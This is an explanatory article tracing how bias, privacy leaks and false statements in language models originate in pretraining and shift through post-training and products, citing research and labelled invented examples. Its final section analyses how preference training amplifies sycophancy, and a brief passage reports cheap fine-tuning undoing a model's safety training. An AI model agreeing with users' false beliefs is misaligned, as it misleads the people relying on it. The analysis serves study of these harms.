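# How harms from language models begin in pretraining and change in chatbots and applications

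## From training text to chatbot to product

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. It produces new text by repeatedly picking a next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do many other products, including software that ranks job applicants, drafts clinical notes or searches case law. Some of these products treat people unfairly, reveal personal details or state falsehoods. These problems may start in the text the model learned from, in the later training that made it an assistant, or in the way a company built its product. The source matters because a fix at one stage may do nothing about a problem introduced at another.

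### The stages in order

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six steps that often overlap, from data collection to monitoring after release. The public knows little about how most leading companies carry out these steps. By contrast, the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, published the training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at successive points in training) for its Olmo 3 family of models, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

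Developers begin by collecting text, mostly web pages, along with academic papers, computer code and encyclopedias, and they filter out much of it before training. Ettinger and colleagues gathered 238 million academic PDFs and kept 108 million after discarding spam, near-duplicates, low-quality text and documents with sensitive personal information. They judged personal information by whether the document was of a type meant for the public, so they would keep a conference paper that names its author's employer but remove a bank statement with the same facts. The developer makes all these choices, though website owners can post a machine-readable notice that tells crawlers to stay away. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss public model whose developers apply such notices even to copies of the web made before the notices were posted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus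 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the selection of training data greatly affects what a finished system can do and tends to do.

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The developer runs the model over the collected text, which is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Olmo 3 processed up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way. The result is a base model, which continues text in the manner of its sources. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 specialised chips, compared with 9 days for everything that followed, so starting again to remove a flaw is expensive.

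All later training by the developer is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million examples. About 300,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and many of the others teach mathematics or programming. After this stage, the model replies as an assistant. The developer controls the stage by choosing the examples, and whoever wrote the answers also has some control.

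Preference training comes next in many recipes. The model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which is judged better. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and the language model is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *Alignment Pretraining* used this method with 150,000 pairs of answers. Preference training changes which of its many possible answers the model tends to give. The developer sets the standard for a better answer, and the raters interpret it. For the smaller Apertus model, Xu and colleagues add a last round of training guided by a published charter of principles,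 so outsiders can at least read the standard.

Pretraining and post-training overlap somewhat. Near the end of pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues added instructions and worked-out reasoning to the training data to prepare the model for post-training. A modern base model has therefore already seen some assistant-like text.

A trained assistant still needs a product around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. The operator writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A memory feature adds notes from earlier conversations to the input. Search adds documents that it fetches when the user asks a question, a technique called retrieval. Filters block some inputs and outputs.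 These parts change what the model receives and what the user sees without changing the model's weights, and the operator can change them overnight. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAAF* that the system a regulator inspects may differ from the one that runs a week later.

Another company often builds the last stage, the application. An airline's customer-service chatbot may run on a model from a company that has never seen the airline's records. The builder can fine-tune the model on its own examples, give it instructions, or connect it to databases and tools. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish the provider of the model from the integrator, who builds software on it, and the deployer, who sets policy and places the system in a workflow. For a clinical tool, these could be an AI laboratory, a software vendor and a hospital. What each must do about a harm depends partly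 on where the harm arose.

### Three flaws

Social bias means the unfair portrayal of a group or unfair decisions about its members. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) calls demeaning portrayal representational harm and the unfair distribution of resources and opportunities allocational harm. As evidence of stereotyped portrayal, it cites tests in which GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, completed an analogy for "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23 percent of the time. One kind of harm can occur without the other, as when a hiring tool scores applicants unfairly but produces no offensive sentences.

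A model or product leaks personal data when it reveals private information about someone to a person who should not have it. The information is often correct, which makes the disclosure harmful. Weidinger and colleagues report that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, reproduced phone numbers and email addresses from web pages without malicious prompting. A product can also expose a document or conversation that someone connected to it after training.

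"False statements" here means false or misleading outputs produced when the user does not want to deceive anyone, so it excludes deliberate disinformation. Bad training text explains this flaw less well than it explains the others. Weidinger and colleagues argue that even training only on correct sentences would not prevent it, because training teaches a model which sentences are likely, and likelihood is an unreliable guide to truth. For example, "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" have nearly the same wording but opposite meanings.

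### Measuring before and after a stage

To find out how a stage affected a harm, testers have to measure the same harm before and after that stage. For example, they could run a fixed set of prompts both times and calculate the share of outputs that show the harm. If the share stays about the same, the later model inherited the harm. If it is clearly higher afterwards, the stage amplified the harm. If the harm was absent before and is present after, the stage created it. If the original form becomes less common while a related form appears or grows, the stage transformed it.

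The rates in the following table are invented. Four companies sell hiring screens, and testers submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which suggests an ethnic group. Each rate is the percentage of pairs in which the minority applicant scores lower minus the percentage in which the other applicant scores lower.

| Invented product | Base model | After post-training | Finished screen | What happened |
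|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen A | 12% | 12% | 12% | Inherited from the base model throughout |
| Screen B | 4% | 12% | 12% | Amplified in post-training |
| Screen C | 0% | 0% | 12% | Created by the application's builder |
| Screen D | 30% | 12% | 12% | Reduced in post-training, the rest inherited |

An auditor who can test only the finished screens gets 12 percent for all four, but they need different repairs because their histories differ. Better pretraining text would not help Screen C, whose builder should look at its own instructions and data. Post-training cut the bias in Screen D by more than half, but the buyer might blame post-training for what remains.

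It takes two tests to detect that a bias has changed form. In another example with invented numbers, a base model agrees with an openly sexist statement 30 percent of the time and its chatbot version does so 1 percent of the time, but the chatbot suggests lower salaries for women in 10 percent of matched cases. If the base model showed the same salary gap, post-training mostly removed one form of bias and left the other unchanged. The bias may have changed form only if the base model's salary gap was smaller or absent.

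A fall in the measured rate of harm can also mislead, because a stage may hide a flaw without removing it. The harm then disappears under the test prompts but returns when somebody rewords the question or a customer trains the model a little further. Testing with a single style of prompt can't show whether the flaw was removed or only hidden.

A base model continues text and a chatbot answers questions, so testers need prompts that work for both, or they may mistake a change of format for a change in the harm. They also need large enough samples. With 200 prompts at each stage, chance alone could easily produce a rise from 12 to 15 percent. Whether a harm appears absent also depends on how many trials testers run, since a model that shows it in none of 200 trials may still have a true rate of around 1 percent.

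The comparison also requires access to both versions of a model, which outsiders often lack. Ettinger and colleagues note that even Qwen 3 32B, whose finished version anyone can download, has no released base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses models whose developers did release both. It compares six base models of 4 to 12 billion weights with their post-trained versions, and for three of them it follows the change from stage to stage. One of the three, Olmo 3 7B, is especially useful because its developers trained a reasoning model and a conversational model from the same base, so any difference between the two must come from post-training.

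### How the idea of inherited harm developed

The best-known warning that flaws pass down this chain comes from Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report by more than 100 people at Stanford University. They coined the term "foundation model" for a model that learns from broad data and that others then adapt to many tasks, and they warned that all the adapted models inherit its defects. They reasoned that a single defect could spread widely because almost all leading language systems of the time came from a handful of models. Because adaptation took little work compared with pretraining, they also expected the underlying model to largely determine many of the harms people experienced.

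The report is more cautious in its details than in its headline. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish intrinsic bias, a property of the foundation model, from extrinsic harm, which people suffer in a particular application. They also name the data used in adaptation as a source of harm. They accept that a model capable of toxic output might be tolerable if application builders take the right precautions. They consider it crucial to trace a harm to its source, both to fix it and to assign responsibility, but say that doing so reliably will take new research.

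A year later Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, set out 21 risks in six areas. They sorted the risks by kind of harm, such as discrimination or misinformation, and looked mainly at "raw" models rather than specific applications. General-purpose chatbots were the exception and had their own area, because some risks, such as a user trusting a human-like program too much, arise only in conversation. The scheme is a good inventory of harms, but it was not meant to show how a harm changes as a model becomes a product.

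Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, gave the Stanford warning a more dramatic name and a formula:

$$CI = g(D_{down}, f(D_{up}, M, A_{up}), A_{down})$$

Here $D_{up}$ is the pretraining data, $M$ the model and $A_{up}$ the pretraining method, so that $f$ yields the pretrained model. $D_{down}$ and $A_{down}$ are the data and method of adaptation, and $g$ yields the harm downstream, meaning later in the chain. The formula is meant to organise research, not to predict quantities. Because it includes adaptation, it allows for two companies that start from the same pretrained model to end up with different amounts of harm. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues cite a finding that fine-tuned models inherit certain security weaknesses from their pretrained parents with a probability of only about 50 percent.

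Some of their other examples are weaker evidence that flaws are inherited from pretraining. They list a drop of about 18 percent in the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chatbot model, on medical questions in languages other than English. A shortage of non-English pretraining text is a likely cause, but testing only the post-trained model cannot rule out that post-training widened the gap. Their warning that fine-tuning may merely conceal a flaw has better support. In one experiment they cite, further training on ten hostile examples, costing under $0.20, weakened a model's safety training. Ten examples are very few to teach harmful behaviour from scratch, so the model probably already had the ability.

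More recent reviews sort harms by stage. In *LLM Harms*, Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 200 works and sorted the harms into five groups along the development timeline: harms before deployment, harms in direct output, misuse, harms to society at large, and harms in downstream applications. Chaturvedi and colleagues use nearly the same groups to determine where accountability should attach, and they add that a harm left unaddressed at one stage resurfaces at the next. Other schemes cover a single problem. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) lists the stages of AI development to locate where bias can enter, and *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) assigns privacy principles and technical controls to four stages, starting with data collection and model training.

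These schemes are useful as lists of places to look, but several of their groups are not really stages. "Direct output" is where a harm becomes visible, which may be far from where it began. *LLM Harms* lists bias as a training-data harm when a model perpetuates historical prejudice and as a direct-output harm when it misrepresents a group. These could be the same flaw or two separate ones, and we would need measurements at both points to find out. Similarly, Chaturvedi and colleagues classify the memorization of personal data in training text as a harm before deployment and its extraction by an attacker as misuse, although an attacker can extract only text that the model has memorized.

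## How pretraining puts social bias into a model

A model that learns to predict the next word can pick up a stereotype even if no sentence in its training text states it. A group only has to appear in the text with a trait more often than with the opposite trait.

### Words that occur together

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how strongly two words go together:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

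Here $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the shares of passages that contain each word, and $p(x,y)$ is the share that contains both. Two unrelated words would appear together in $p(x)p(y)$ of passages, so their PMI would be log 1, or 0. A positive PMI means that the words appear together more often than chance would predict.

Suppose, with invented figures, that "elderly" appears in 1 percent of passages and "forgetful" in 0.5 percent. By chance, both words would appear in 0.005 percent of passages. If they appear together in 0.02 percent, four times the chance rate, their PMI is log 4. "Punctual" is as common as "forgetful" but appears with "elderly" in only 0.005 percent of passages, so that pair has a PMI of 0. Of the passages that mention "elderly", 2 percent then contain "forgetful" and 0.5 percent contain "punctual". A model that matches these frequencies will make "forgetful" about four times as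 probable as "punctual" in a sentence about an elderly person, other things being equal. Real models use all the preceding words, so counts of pairs are only a rough guide. The frequencies also do not show whether a trait is common among elderly people or just often written about.

Pretraining text can underrepresent women in the workforce, and models trained on it can reproduce that bias. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) examined Dolma, a public pretraining collection of about 3 trillion tokens. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than male words, and women were rarer in the text than in American employment statistics. When OLMo 7B, a base model trained on Dolma, wrote about the occupations, its gender proportions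 closely followed these counts, with women slightly rarer still. Its post-trained versions mentioned women more often but kept the stereotyped pattern of who does which job. Some of that increase may come from the test format, because the base model received unfinished sentences and the post-trained versions received questions.

### When the bias appears

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked bias across more than 780 checkpoints, including models from 10 random seeds and 25 recipes of pretraining data. They used CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two published collections of sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical, but one fits a stereotype. For example, "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" is paired with the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy".

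The test does not ask the model a question. It takes the log-probability that the model assigns to each whole sentence, divides it by the sentence's length in bytes, and counts how often the stereotyped sentence comes out ahead:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\frac{\log P(s_i)}{\text{bytes}(s_i)}>\frac{\log P(a_i)}{\text{bytes}(a_i)}\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the stereotyped sentence of pair $i$ and $a_i$ is its counterpart, and the bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The test works on both base models and chatbots, so its results can be compared across stages. Yahia and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice test, but early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer, and the smaller models strongly favoured particular answer letters.

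The following scores on CrowS-Pairs are for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about 1 billion weights.

| Point in training | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 20.7% | 34.1% |
| Step 10,000 | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 34.2% | 49.5% |
| Step 130,000 | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 43.2% | 57.1% |
| Step 1,907,359 | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.4% | 43.2% | 57.1% |
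| After post-training | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 44.1% | 60.4% |

The overall score rose by 12 points in the first 130,000 steps, about 7 percent of pretraining, and by less than 2 points in the remaining steps. With 1,677 pairs, the margin of error is around 2.4 points, so the later rise could be due to chance. Larger OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, and the Pythia models, an older open family, also picked up most of their bias early.

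The change in a model's score during training is better evidence of learned bias than the final score. A model that has learned no stereotypes does not necessarily score 50 percent. Before training, the weights are random and the model cannot have learned any stereotype, yet the first row of the table shows scores from 21 percent for religion to 57 percent for gender. Those differences must come from the sentences themselves, perhaps from the length or spelling of the words. The final religion score of 44 percent would seem to show a bias against religious stereotypes, but it is more than double the score before training.

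Bias rose at about the same time as the model's general language skill, which Yahia and colleagues measured by how well it predicted the last word of a passage. We would expect this if both came from learning word statistics, but many things improve early in training and would show the same pattern. For a more specific test, they used the text to calculate the PMI between the group word and the stereotyped trait in each sentence pair, counting two words as together if they stood within 40 words of each other. They then subtracted the PMI between the group word and the opposite trait. In the Italian example, this is PMI(Italy, lazy) minus PMI(Italy, diligent).

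They compared these differences with the model's preferences on the same pairs, using a rank correlation adjusted for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was not positive before training. From step 2,000 onwards it was positive and statistically significant on both collections of sentences, for both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. In OLMo 2 1B, it rose sharply early and then stayed roughly level, including through post-training. So the model tends to lean towards the stereotype on the same pairs as the text does. This supports the co-occurrence account, but does not show that removing some of the text would remove the bias.

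### Changing the text

Comparing the 25 data recipes comes closer to testing that. Each recipe was used to train a model with the same architecture and about 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. All 25 models scored above 50 percent on both collections of sentences, with scores of 52 to 60 percent on CrowS-Pairs and 59 to 64 percent on StereoSet.

Removing posts from Reddit, a large discussion site, moved the gender scores closer to 50 percent on both collections but moved the race scores in opposite directions. The overall CrowS-Pairs score hardly changed, from 56.2 to 56.3 percent. Removing Flan, a collection of language tasks with answers, lowered the overall score to 55.3 percent but raised the score for stereotypes about physical appearance. A blend of 75 percent DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web collection, and 25 percent Dolma scored 63.5 percent on StereoSet, higher than the models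 trained on only one of the two, which scored 61.9 and 61.0 percent. Keeping only the top tenth of documents ranked by a quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one web collection and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

Many of these differences are small enough to be noise. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten Pythia models with 410 million weights that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training text. The models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged over about 4 points. Scores for physical appearance ranged over 19 points, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the range amounts to 14 pairs. The comparison includes only one seed per data recipe, so the small changes after removing Reddit are weak evidence of its effect.

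One difference is too large to dismiss easily. DCLM-Baseline gave a CrowS-Pairs score of 59.2 percent, but the strictest version, for which a classifier for educational text selected 3 percent of the documents, gave 52.0 percent. The StereoSet score fell only from 61.9 to 60.0 percent. The choice of text can therefore probably change the amount of bias, but a source's bad reputation doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing it.

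### Inside the model before and after post-training

The score could stay the same after post-training even if the model now arrived at the same preference through different internal computations. To check, Yahia and colleagues traced activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes for each token at each layer, in base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They used StereoSet sentences about gender, race and profession.

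The procedure has three runs. A clean run records the activations for an ordinary sentence. A corrupted run adds random noise to the representation of the group word, such as "Italy", which weakens the cue for the stereotype. A third run keeps the noise but restores the clean activation at one token and one layer. If $D$ is the average log-probability of the stereotyped sentences minus that of their counterparts, the share of the lost preference that the restoration recovers is

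$$\mathrm{NIE}=\frac{D_{\text{restored}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. For gender in OLMo 2 1B, restoring the group word at the first layer recovered 0.70 of the lost preference in the base model and 0.69 in the post-trained model. Yahia and colleagues then transplanted activations between the two versions. At that position, the transplant changed the recovery by at most 0.024 in all three families and in both directions. The strength of the preferences shifted somewhat. For stereotypes about professions, $D$ rose by 14 percent in OLMo 2 and 10 percent in Qwen2.5. It fell by 9 percent in Llama 3.2, though that could be chance.

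These results fit the view that post-training leaves the learned associations in place. That is partly to be expected, because post-training barely changed the weights. The typical similarity between matching blocks of weights before and after post-training was at least 0.987 in each family, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The tracing also accounts for only part of the bias. In the OLMo 2 base model, adding noise to the group word removed about 40 percent of the gender preference, so the rest must depend on other parts of the sentence. Sentence probabilities are also weak evidence of how a chatbot treats people when it is given a task. In that setting, post-training can strengthen bias that the chatbot's answers would reject if it were asked about the bias directly.

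### Swapping the training that follows

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used an experiment they call cross-tuning to test whether pretraining or fine-tuning determines a model's biases. They applied supervised fine-tuning to two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, using each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each combination with three different random seeds, giving 12 models. If pretraining determined the final biases, they should be more similar between models that shared a base model than between models that shared a dataset. The reverse should hold if the instruction data determined them.

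The experiment tested for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. In the anchoring test, a model chooses what share of a budget to allocate, with or without first being asked whether it would allocate more than 74 percent. The difference between the two answers gives a score from −1 to 1. Only a few of the 32, such as stereotyping and favouring one's own group, also involve social bias, so the experiment is indirect evidence about the unfair treatment of social groups.

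Each model ends up with a list of 32 scores. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models by base model and by instruction dataset, and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping to measure how closely the lists clustered. For a single model this is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance from the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance from the other group. The average over all models is near 0 when models are about as close to the other group as to their own, and near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Only grouping by base model was significantly better than chance. A clustering algorithm that split the models into two groups without using labels also reached 0.104, and its groups largely matched the two base models.

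Pretraining mattered more, but its score of 0.104 is low. Models with different base models were on average only about 12 percent farther apart than models with the same one. When Itzhak and colleagues used separate scores for individual test scenarios, the dataset also had a significant effect, scoring 0.034 compared with 0.066 for the base model.

The two base models also differ in architecture and size, so the result cannot isolate the pretraining text as the cause. To save computing, Itzhak and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have limited the instruction data's effect. They found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned in full, which partly eases this concern.

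However, the base models showed little of some of these biases. One test measures the tendency to judge a logically valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable. T5 scored −0.03 on it before fine-tuning and 0.50 afterwards, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. The biases mostly kept these opposite directions when the datasets were swapped. Comparing the stages alone would suggest that fine-tuning created both biases, while swapping the datasets would suggest that the base model determined their directions. Itzhak and colleagues reconcile these findings by assuming that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning exposes, but they do not measure the latent bias directly.

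### The bias transfer hypothesis

Experiments on smaller models had suggested the opposite. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested what they named the "bias transfer hypothesis", the theory that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning for a task. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to make two classifiers, one to identify a person's occupation from an online biography, using a collection of more than 400,000, and one to flag toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages.

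For the occupation task, Steed and colleagues measured bias in the base model by the probabilities it gave to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". They measured bias in the finished classifier by how often it identified the right occupation for women and for men, using the pronouns in the original biographies to determine gender. The classifier's input left out those pronouns but kept words such as "mother".

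They then changed the base model before fine-tuning by adding noise to its weights, applying an algorithm meant to remove gender associations, or skipping pretraining. None of this made much difference to the occupation classifier. It remained 1.3 times as likely to identify male surgeons correctly as female ones, however strongly they applied the algorithm. Even without pretraining, its gender gaps across occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary model.

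In a regression, the fine-tuning data accounted for most of the final bias. The classifier's success rate for women relative to men rose 6.5 percent with a 10 percent rise in the share of women's biographies within an occupation. It rose only 0.5 percent when the base model's bias was reduced by about as much as the algorithm had reduced it for nurses. The base model mattered more for toxicity than for occupations. False alarms rose 3.7 percent with a large increase in the base model's negative associations with a group, and 6.3 percent with a 10 percent rise in toxic mentions of the group in the fine-tuning data.

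But the same experiments also show that a pretrained model's bias can persist after the fine-tuning data is corrected. When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of women's and men's biographies, the pretrained classifier's biases hardly changed. When they deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay", the pretrained toxicity classifier's pattern of false alarms still correlated at 0.93 with the original. A classifier without pretraining lost the pattern entirely. Although fine-tuning data was enough to create the bias, removing the obvious source from that data did not eliminate it, presumably because the model had already learned during pretraining how people use these words.

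In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated the two tasks with BERT, a similar model with 110 million weights, and again found that the fine-tuning data explained more of the final bias. Balancing the biographies failed for them too, but deleting 75 words that BERT's representations placed close to "he" and "she" reduced the bias for every occupation.

Other early work gave more support to the idea that bias, and the effects of reducing it, can carry over through fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues cite *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) as showing that an extra round of training to reduce bias can still help after a model is fine-tuned. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that pretrained models' biases could survive fine-tuning on data that did not contain those biases.

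### Why the results differ

The task probably explains much of this. The biographies gave RoBERTa hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of what the test measured, with their own gender imbalance. General instruction data covers many subjects and may contain little that would change what a model has learned about nurses and surgeons. If so, specialised fine-tuning could override an association that ordinary post-training leaves in place.

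The models also differ. RoBERTa and BERT learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, and even the largest models of this kind were far smaller than today's chatbots. OLMo and Llama use only the text that comes before. Companies often adapt such models by prompting alone, without further training that could overwrite learned associations.

Steed and colleagues measured bias by word probabilities before fine-tuning and by error rates afterwards, and two different measures may correlate weakly even when the underlying bias is the same. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, used one measure throughout. They gave models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and recorded how much more often the model chose each occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". Across 40 occupations, the bias in plain next-word prediction correlated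 at 0.94 or more with the bias after prompting, in versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral. Some carry-over is expected, since prompting does not alter the weights. Instruction tuning does alter them, so a separate comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions is stronger evidence that bias carries over. The bias became somewhat weaker after tuning, but for Mistral and Falcon the correlation was above 0.98.

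A correlation like this tracks which occupations lean male or female, and it can stay high while the amount of bias falls. In Llama 3 70B, prompting cut the average bias from 22 to 10 percent, but the correlation was still 0.94. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), also tested instructions. Asking Llama 3 8B to promote gender equality reduced its average bias from 28 to 26 percent, and asking it to embrace misogyny raised it to 33 percent. The instructions had almost no effect on the pattern across occupations.

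Post-training can also change how often a model portrays people as women. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3 write stories about people described only by their occupation and education. Each stage of post-training further raised the odds that the model would make the person a woman.

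## How preference training amplifies tendencies of the base model

Preference training can make a chatbot agree with users' mistaken beliefs, whether stated or implied, more often than the model it started from. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. How much it grows depends on how often the starting model already agrees with such beliefs and how much more the training rewards agreeing with users than correcting them.

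### From comparisons to a new model

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. Some of the model's sampled answers agree with the user, and others explain that muscle cannot become fat. Raters see two of these answers at a time and choose the one they prefer.

The reward model turns these choices into a score $r(x,y)$ for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer $y$ to another answer $y'$ depends only on the difference between the scores:

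$$P(y \succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. When one scores 0.5 higher, its chance rises to 62 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

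$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the probability that the model gives each possible answer. The KL divergence measures how far those probabilities have moved from the starting ones, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so training favours high rewards more strongly. Despite the label "base", the starting model has usually already had supervised fine-tuning.

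The policy that solves this problem is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. Real training only approximates this solution.

### When a tendency grows

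Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this formula to work out when a behaviour becomes more common. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. They proved that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\,e^{\beta r}\right)$$

The left side, the change in how often the behaviour occurs, is positive exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with the weight $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's answers. This holds for any behaviour, including giving stereotyped or overconfident answers. In principle, a developer could predict the direction of the change before training by sampling answers from the starting model and scoring them.

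For a simple example with invented numbers, suppose that 30 percent of the starting model's answers agree with a false belief. Agreeing answers all earn a reward of 1.0 and correcting answers all earn 0.5. At $\beta=1$, the new share of agreeing answers is

$$\frac{0.3\,e^{1.0}}{0.3\,e^{1.0}+0.7\,e^{0.5}}=\frac{0.815}{0.815+1.154}\approx 0.41$$

The table gives the result for stronger training, and for a model that starts by agreeing only 1 percent of the time.

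| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 7% | 60% |

In both rows, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5\beta}$, which is 1.65 at $\beta=1$. But the rise in percentage points is also proportional to the share of agreeing answers times the share of correcting answers. That product is 0.21 for the first model and about 0.01 for the second, so at $\beta=1$ agreement rises by 11 points in the first and 0.6 points in the second. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification almost disappears when the starting model is confident of the right answer. However, the last column shows that strong enough training can still make a rare behaviour common.

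An inherited tendency and a biased reward therefore work together, and blaming only one can be misleading. A tester could easily miss the second model's 1 percent rate before training. If agreement then reached 60 percent, the tester might wrongly conclude that preference training had created the behaviour rather than amplified it.

Rewards also vary within each group of answers, and a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose that every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while 90 percent of correcting answers get 0 and the other 10 percent get 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average reward, and their share rises from 30 to 31 percent at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=1$ their share falls to 7 percent, because the few excellent corrections receive most of the weight.

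### Where the reward gap comes from

Raters can favour agreement without noticing it. To measure this bias, Shapira and colleagues consider only pairs with one agreeing answer, $y_1$, and one correcting answer, $y_0$, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one:

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

If the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, $B(x)$ equals the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers. The gap of 0.5 in the example would arise if raters chose the agreeing answer 62 percent of the time. When the reward model fits the preferences imperfectly, the gap is still positive if $B(x)$ is large enough compared with the error.

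Winning most comparisons does not guarantee a higher average reward. If nine-tenths of the answers that agree with the user win 60 percent of their comparisons, and the rest win only 1 percent, agreeing answers win 54 percent overall. But their average reward is lower than that of the answers they are compared with, because the ones that almost always lose get very low scores.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. In the second case, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

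Researchers have tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and either added a user's guess, such as "I think the answer is yes", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to correct, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreement earned a higher average reward on 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and correction did on most of the others. Training on these scores would therefore push a model toward agreement on some questions and toward correction on others. The instructions may also have changed the tone of the answers, in which case part of the difference in reward reflects higher scores for encouraging language.

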